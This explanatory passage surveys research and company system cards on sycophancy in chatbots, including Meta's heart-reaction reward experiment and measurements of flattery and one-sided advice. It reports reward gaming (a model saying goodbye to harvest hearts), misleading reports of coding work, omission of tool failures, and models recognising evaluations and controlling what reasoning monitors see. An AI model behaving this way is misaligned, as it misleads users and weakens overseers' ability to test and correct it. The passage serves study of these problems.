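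OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let problems like deception block a release even when the numbers look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. In its first account, it said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. That would change what training rewards, much as hindsight ratings did for Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant. A release test instead accepts or rejects a whole model. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, they may end up with an honest model or with one whose sycophancy the test doesn't detect.

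### Hearts as a reward

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward. About one reply in a thousand received a heart, so the researchers built a dataset of a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. They then trained a small model to predict from the conversation whether a reply would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts.

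The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with user retention. When the share of hearts in a new user's reactions was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-up. But the predictor also penalised appropriate refusals, because users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the data with a safety classifier hardly helped, so the team used separate rewards for safety and helpfulness to correct the user rating.

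Three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model differed only in the weight that training gave the heart reward. Users were randomly assigned to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
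| Visible gaming, in the researchers' judgement | No | No | Yes |

The effect was small in absolute terms, since even the 28% rise only took hearts from about 1.0 to 1.28 per thousand replies. The 9.7% rise is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Still, random assignment makes this much stronger evidence about cause than the GPT-4o episode.

The goodbyes arose because people tended to react as they left, like the users in Nie and colleagues' data. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and the version with the heaviest weight learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye repeatedly.

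The researchers found no visible gaming at the lower weight because that version did not repeat itself. But its use of "bye" had nearly tripled, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Reducing the weight removed the obvious repetition but left a milder habit that a developer looking only for repeated goodbyes would have missed. The milder habit is not manipulation, though, and a chatbot that ends conversations early may annoy people more than it misleads them.

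It is harder to say whether the heart reward also taught the model to mislead people. Both versions became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation in relationship advice made people less willing to apologise. The Meta team examined the changes with a classifier for positive tone and by reading examples. They concede that this approach misses finer changes, so they could have missed an increase in subtle agreement with one side of a quarrel. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. This should discourage needless goodbyes, but it would discourage one-sided advice only if the helpfulness model gives such advice a low score.

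### What companies measured in 2026

System cards, the documents in which companies describe their tests of new models, give a partial view of current practice. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to train its models. The data and training chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes diverse datasets and reinforcement learning for reasoning, but doesn't mention ratings. At least one test does use user reports, measuring accuracy on conversations where users had complained of factual errors.

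In October 2025, OpenAI also introduced tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for replies about mental health. It now runs both as long conversations with simulated users who adapt to the model's replies. GPT-6 Astra did better on these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave misleading reports of its own coding work about a quarter as often.

One of the simplest tests resembles the booking case. The model receives a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI records a failure whenever the model's final message does not acknowledge this, and Astra failed about a tenth as often as Sol. The test covers omissions as well as false claims, so a model that changed the subject or asked for more details would fail, as would one that invented search results. This is the best public evidence that a recent model less often makes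 a kind of omission that the vetoing judge in the booking experiment let through. But the test doesn't include a user who dislikes bad news. OpenAI built several of its alignment tests after training had finished, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to pass them, but it doesn't say that the search test was one of them.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. A company that tracked only sycophancy would have missed this increase. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's audits also look for less obvious dishonesty, including important omissions, deception of users and encouragement of delusions,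 and that the company's standard of honesty rules out statements that are technically true but misleading.

Newer cards show less uniform progress on safety in general. In September 2026, Anthropic reported mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 on a set of tests that includes user wellbeing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds some decline on harmlessness measures in the November card, but suspects that the model is often right and the scoring rules wrong. Neither result is specifically about sycophancy.

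Outside researchers' comparisons of Google's Gemini models with other chatbots give conflicting results. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested how five models that handle both images and text reasoned under pressure from the user. When the pressure was a plain statement, sycophantic reasoning ranged from 31.5% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 78.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two benchmarks that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Among these models, Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures open agreement with users' factual claims, and the least on ELEPHANT, which measures subtler ways of protecting a user's self-image.

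### Praise, agreement and silence

If corrections had removed obvious flattery and left the rest, current models should rarely flatter. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured flattery separately from agreement, since a model can praise someone while disagreeing with them. They count praise as excessive if it goes beyond what the user's contribution deserves. The amount of deserved praise is

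$$W = a\,\sigma\!\left(b_0 + b_1\,(V - E)\right)$$

where $V$ is the quality of the contribution, $E$ is the quality expected of that user, σ is the logistic function, and $a$, $b_0$ and $b_1$ are numbers fitted to human judgements. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum therefore deserves more praise than an engineer who does the same. The score adds up any praise beyond $W$, with separate terms for praise of the person, the effort and the result.

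By this measure, 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise. Rates varied more by topic than by model. Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of replies about chemistry but 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9%. Obvious flattery therefore persisted in these models, and it was most common on topics with no answer key. It was also not always easy to detect. The researchers' score reached 0.919 in separating excessive from deserved praise, on a scale where chance is 0.5, but GPT-5.4 acting as a general judge scored only 0.700. What counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste, and two experienced teachers agreed only moderately with the researchers' judgements.

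Flattery is easier to identify than some other forms of sycophancy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-2 to respond to 948 situations involving social pressure by agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, or agreeing to avoid conflict. GPT-4o-mini then classified the motive from the text. It was right for 72.0% of the flattering replies, 48.6% of the warm ones and 18.7% of those that avoided conflict. Random guessing among the five available labels would be right about 20% of the time.

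Classifiers that read the text often confused conflict avoidance with warmth, but a judge that picks the wrong motive may still flag the reply as sycophantic. These figures therefore do not mean that four in five conflict-avoiding replies would escape a detector. Probes of the model's internal activity distinguished the motives perfectly, and were still 96.7% accurate when the situation rather than an instruction prompted the behaviour. A company trying to detect conflict avoidance might do better with a probe than with a judge that reads the text, although the researchers tested only one family of models.

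Some sycophantic replies contain neither praise nor open agreement. A user might ask how to make a partner admit they were wrong, and the chatbot might offer five tactics without asking whether the partner was wrong. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls this *premise endorsement* and argues that tests based on agreement or factual error can miss it. The paper proposes calling a reply sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply moves towards the cue, and this makes the reply less accurate, critical or complete, so warmth alone doesn't count. The rule has been tried on only 48 examples, so it doesn't yet provide an estimate of how common such replies are.

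Users may react differently to each form of sycophancy, which would affect what a chatbot learns from their ratings. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked 877 people to rate a chatbot after reading its conversation with someone else. The answers fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. People tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, while uncritical agreement had no clear effect. If users rate their own chats in the same way, ordinary ratings would discourage heavy flattery without any detector, but do little to discourage quiet agreement. A shift from heavy flattery to quiet agreement would then look just like the result of a partial correction. But people may be more tolerant of flattery when they receive it themselves, as the users who tried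 the new GPT-4o seem to have been.

### Have the models simply improved?

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra may have scored better because they really are less sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while greater size and training in reasoning made models more resistant to it. A model that checks a user's claim before answering should be less likely to endorse a mistake, either openly or by implication. Astra's result with the broken search tool fits this explanation, because a model could pass that test only by admitting the problem.

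Improvement could also come from parts of training that don't involve ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed sycophancy through every published stage of several open models, including OLMo and Tülu, and found that it arises mainly in pretraining and in supervised training on example replies, not in the later training on preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results varied across datasets, which also suggests that some preference data encourage flattery more than others. If commercial models are similar, better example replies could reduce open and implicit sycophancy together. OpenAI says its alignment improvements for Astra range from the make-up of the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning.

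These findings may not apply to a chatbot that learns on-policy from live ratings, because OLMo and Tülu were trained with direct preference optimization, an off-policy method. Models trained with it adapted little in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

The widest comparison over time shows no clear improvement up to early 2026. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 messages to 54 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each message asked for help with a decision, such as how to invest, and revealed which way the user was leaning. Another model then counted the arguments for and against that leaning in each reply. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance had grown slightly since 2024, but by no more than chance could explain. Separate scores for flattery and agreement showed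 no significant trend either.

This undermines both simple accounts, because neither selective argument, an implicit form of sycophancy, nor flattery, an obvious one, had clearly declined. However, the study predates Sonnet 5 and Astra and covers only the first reply to each message. About a quarter of the replies contained no arguments for or against, and the researchers counted these as balanced.

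Conlon and Schwardmann also give a reason to expect little growth in flattery. In their experiment with 1,500 people, participants found a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. They did prefer GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, so users' preferences can favour better models without favouring more sycophantic ones. The ordinary chatbot made one-sided arguments, but on average its advice moved people's choices away from their first inclination by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it also gave them useful information. The researchers accept that sycophancy may do more harm in matters closer to a person's identity or pride.

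### Why public scores cannot identify the cause

An observer can attribute a change in behaviour to a correction only by comparing two models that differ in nothing else. Released models almost never allow this comparison. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o differed from its predecessor in its rewards, memory and data. OpenAI changed the pretraining data, the reinforcement learning and the safety training between Sol and Astra. Meta did isolate one reward by varying the weight given to users' heart reactions, but it left the safety and helpfulness rewards unchanged, so its results don't show what those corrections achieved.

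Companies mostly keep their training rewards secret. If a company penalises flattery during training, obvious flattery should fall faster than implicit agreement. The same could happen if the company trains on better example replies, or if users dislike flattery. Outsiders who see only the finished model can't tell these causes apart.

A score can also fall while the total amount of sycophancy stays the same. Suppose 20% of an old model's replies are flattering and another 10% accept a false premise without challenging it. If a test detects 90% of the flattery but only 20% of the accepted premises, the model's score is 20%. If a new model flatters in 5% of replies and accepts false premises in 25%, the score falls to 9.5%, although the total is still 30%. If it instead accepted false premises in only 10% of replies, the total would halve and the score would be 6.5%. The score falls sharply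 in both cases, so it can't show whether sycophancy became less common or only changed form. In laboratory experiments by Williams and colleagues, standard benchmarks similarly barely registered the manipulation that models had learned. Scoring each form separately would help, but only for forms that someone has thought to measure.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* reports that results depend on how the researcher reaches the model, so a score from one access mode may not describe what people meet in another. Models also increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentioned being under evaluation significantly more often than earlier models did. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. Some of the recent improvement may therefore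 appear only in tests, and monitors that read a model's reasoning may be less able to reveal this than they were a year ago.
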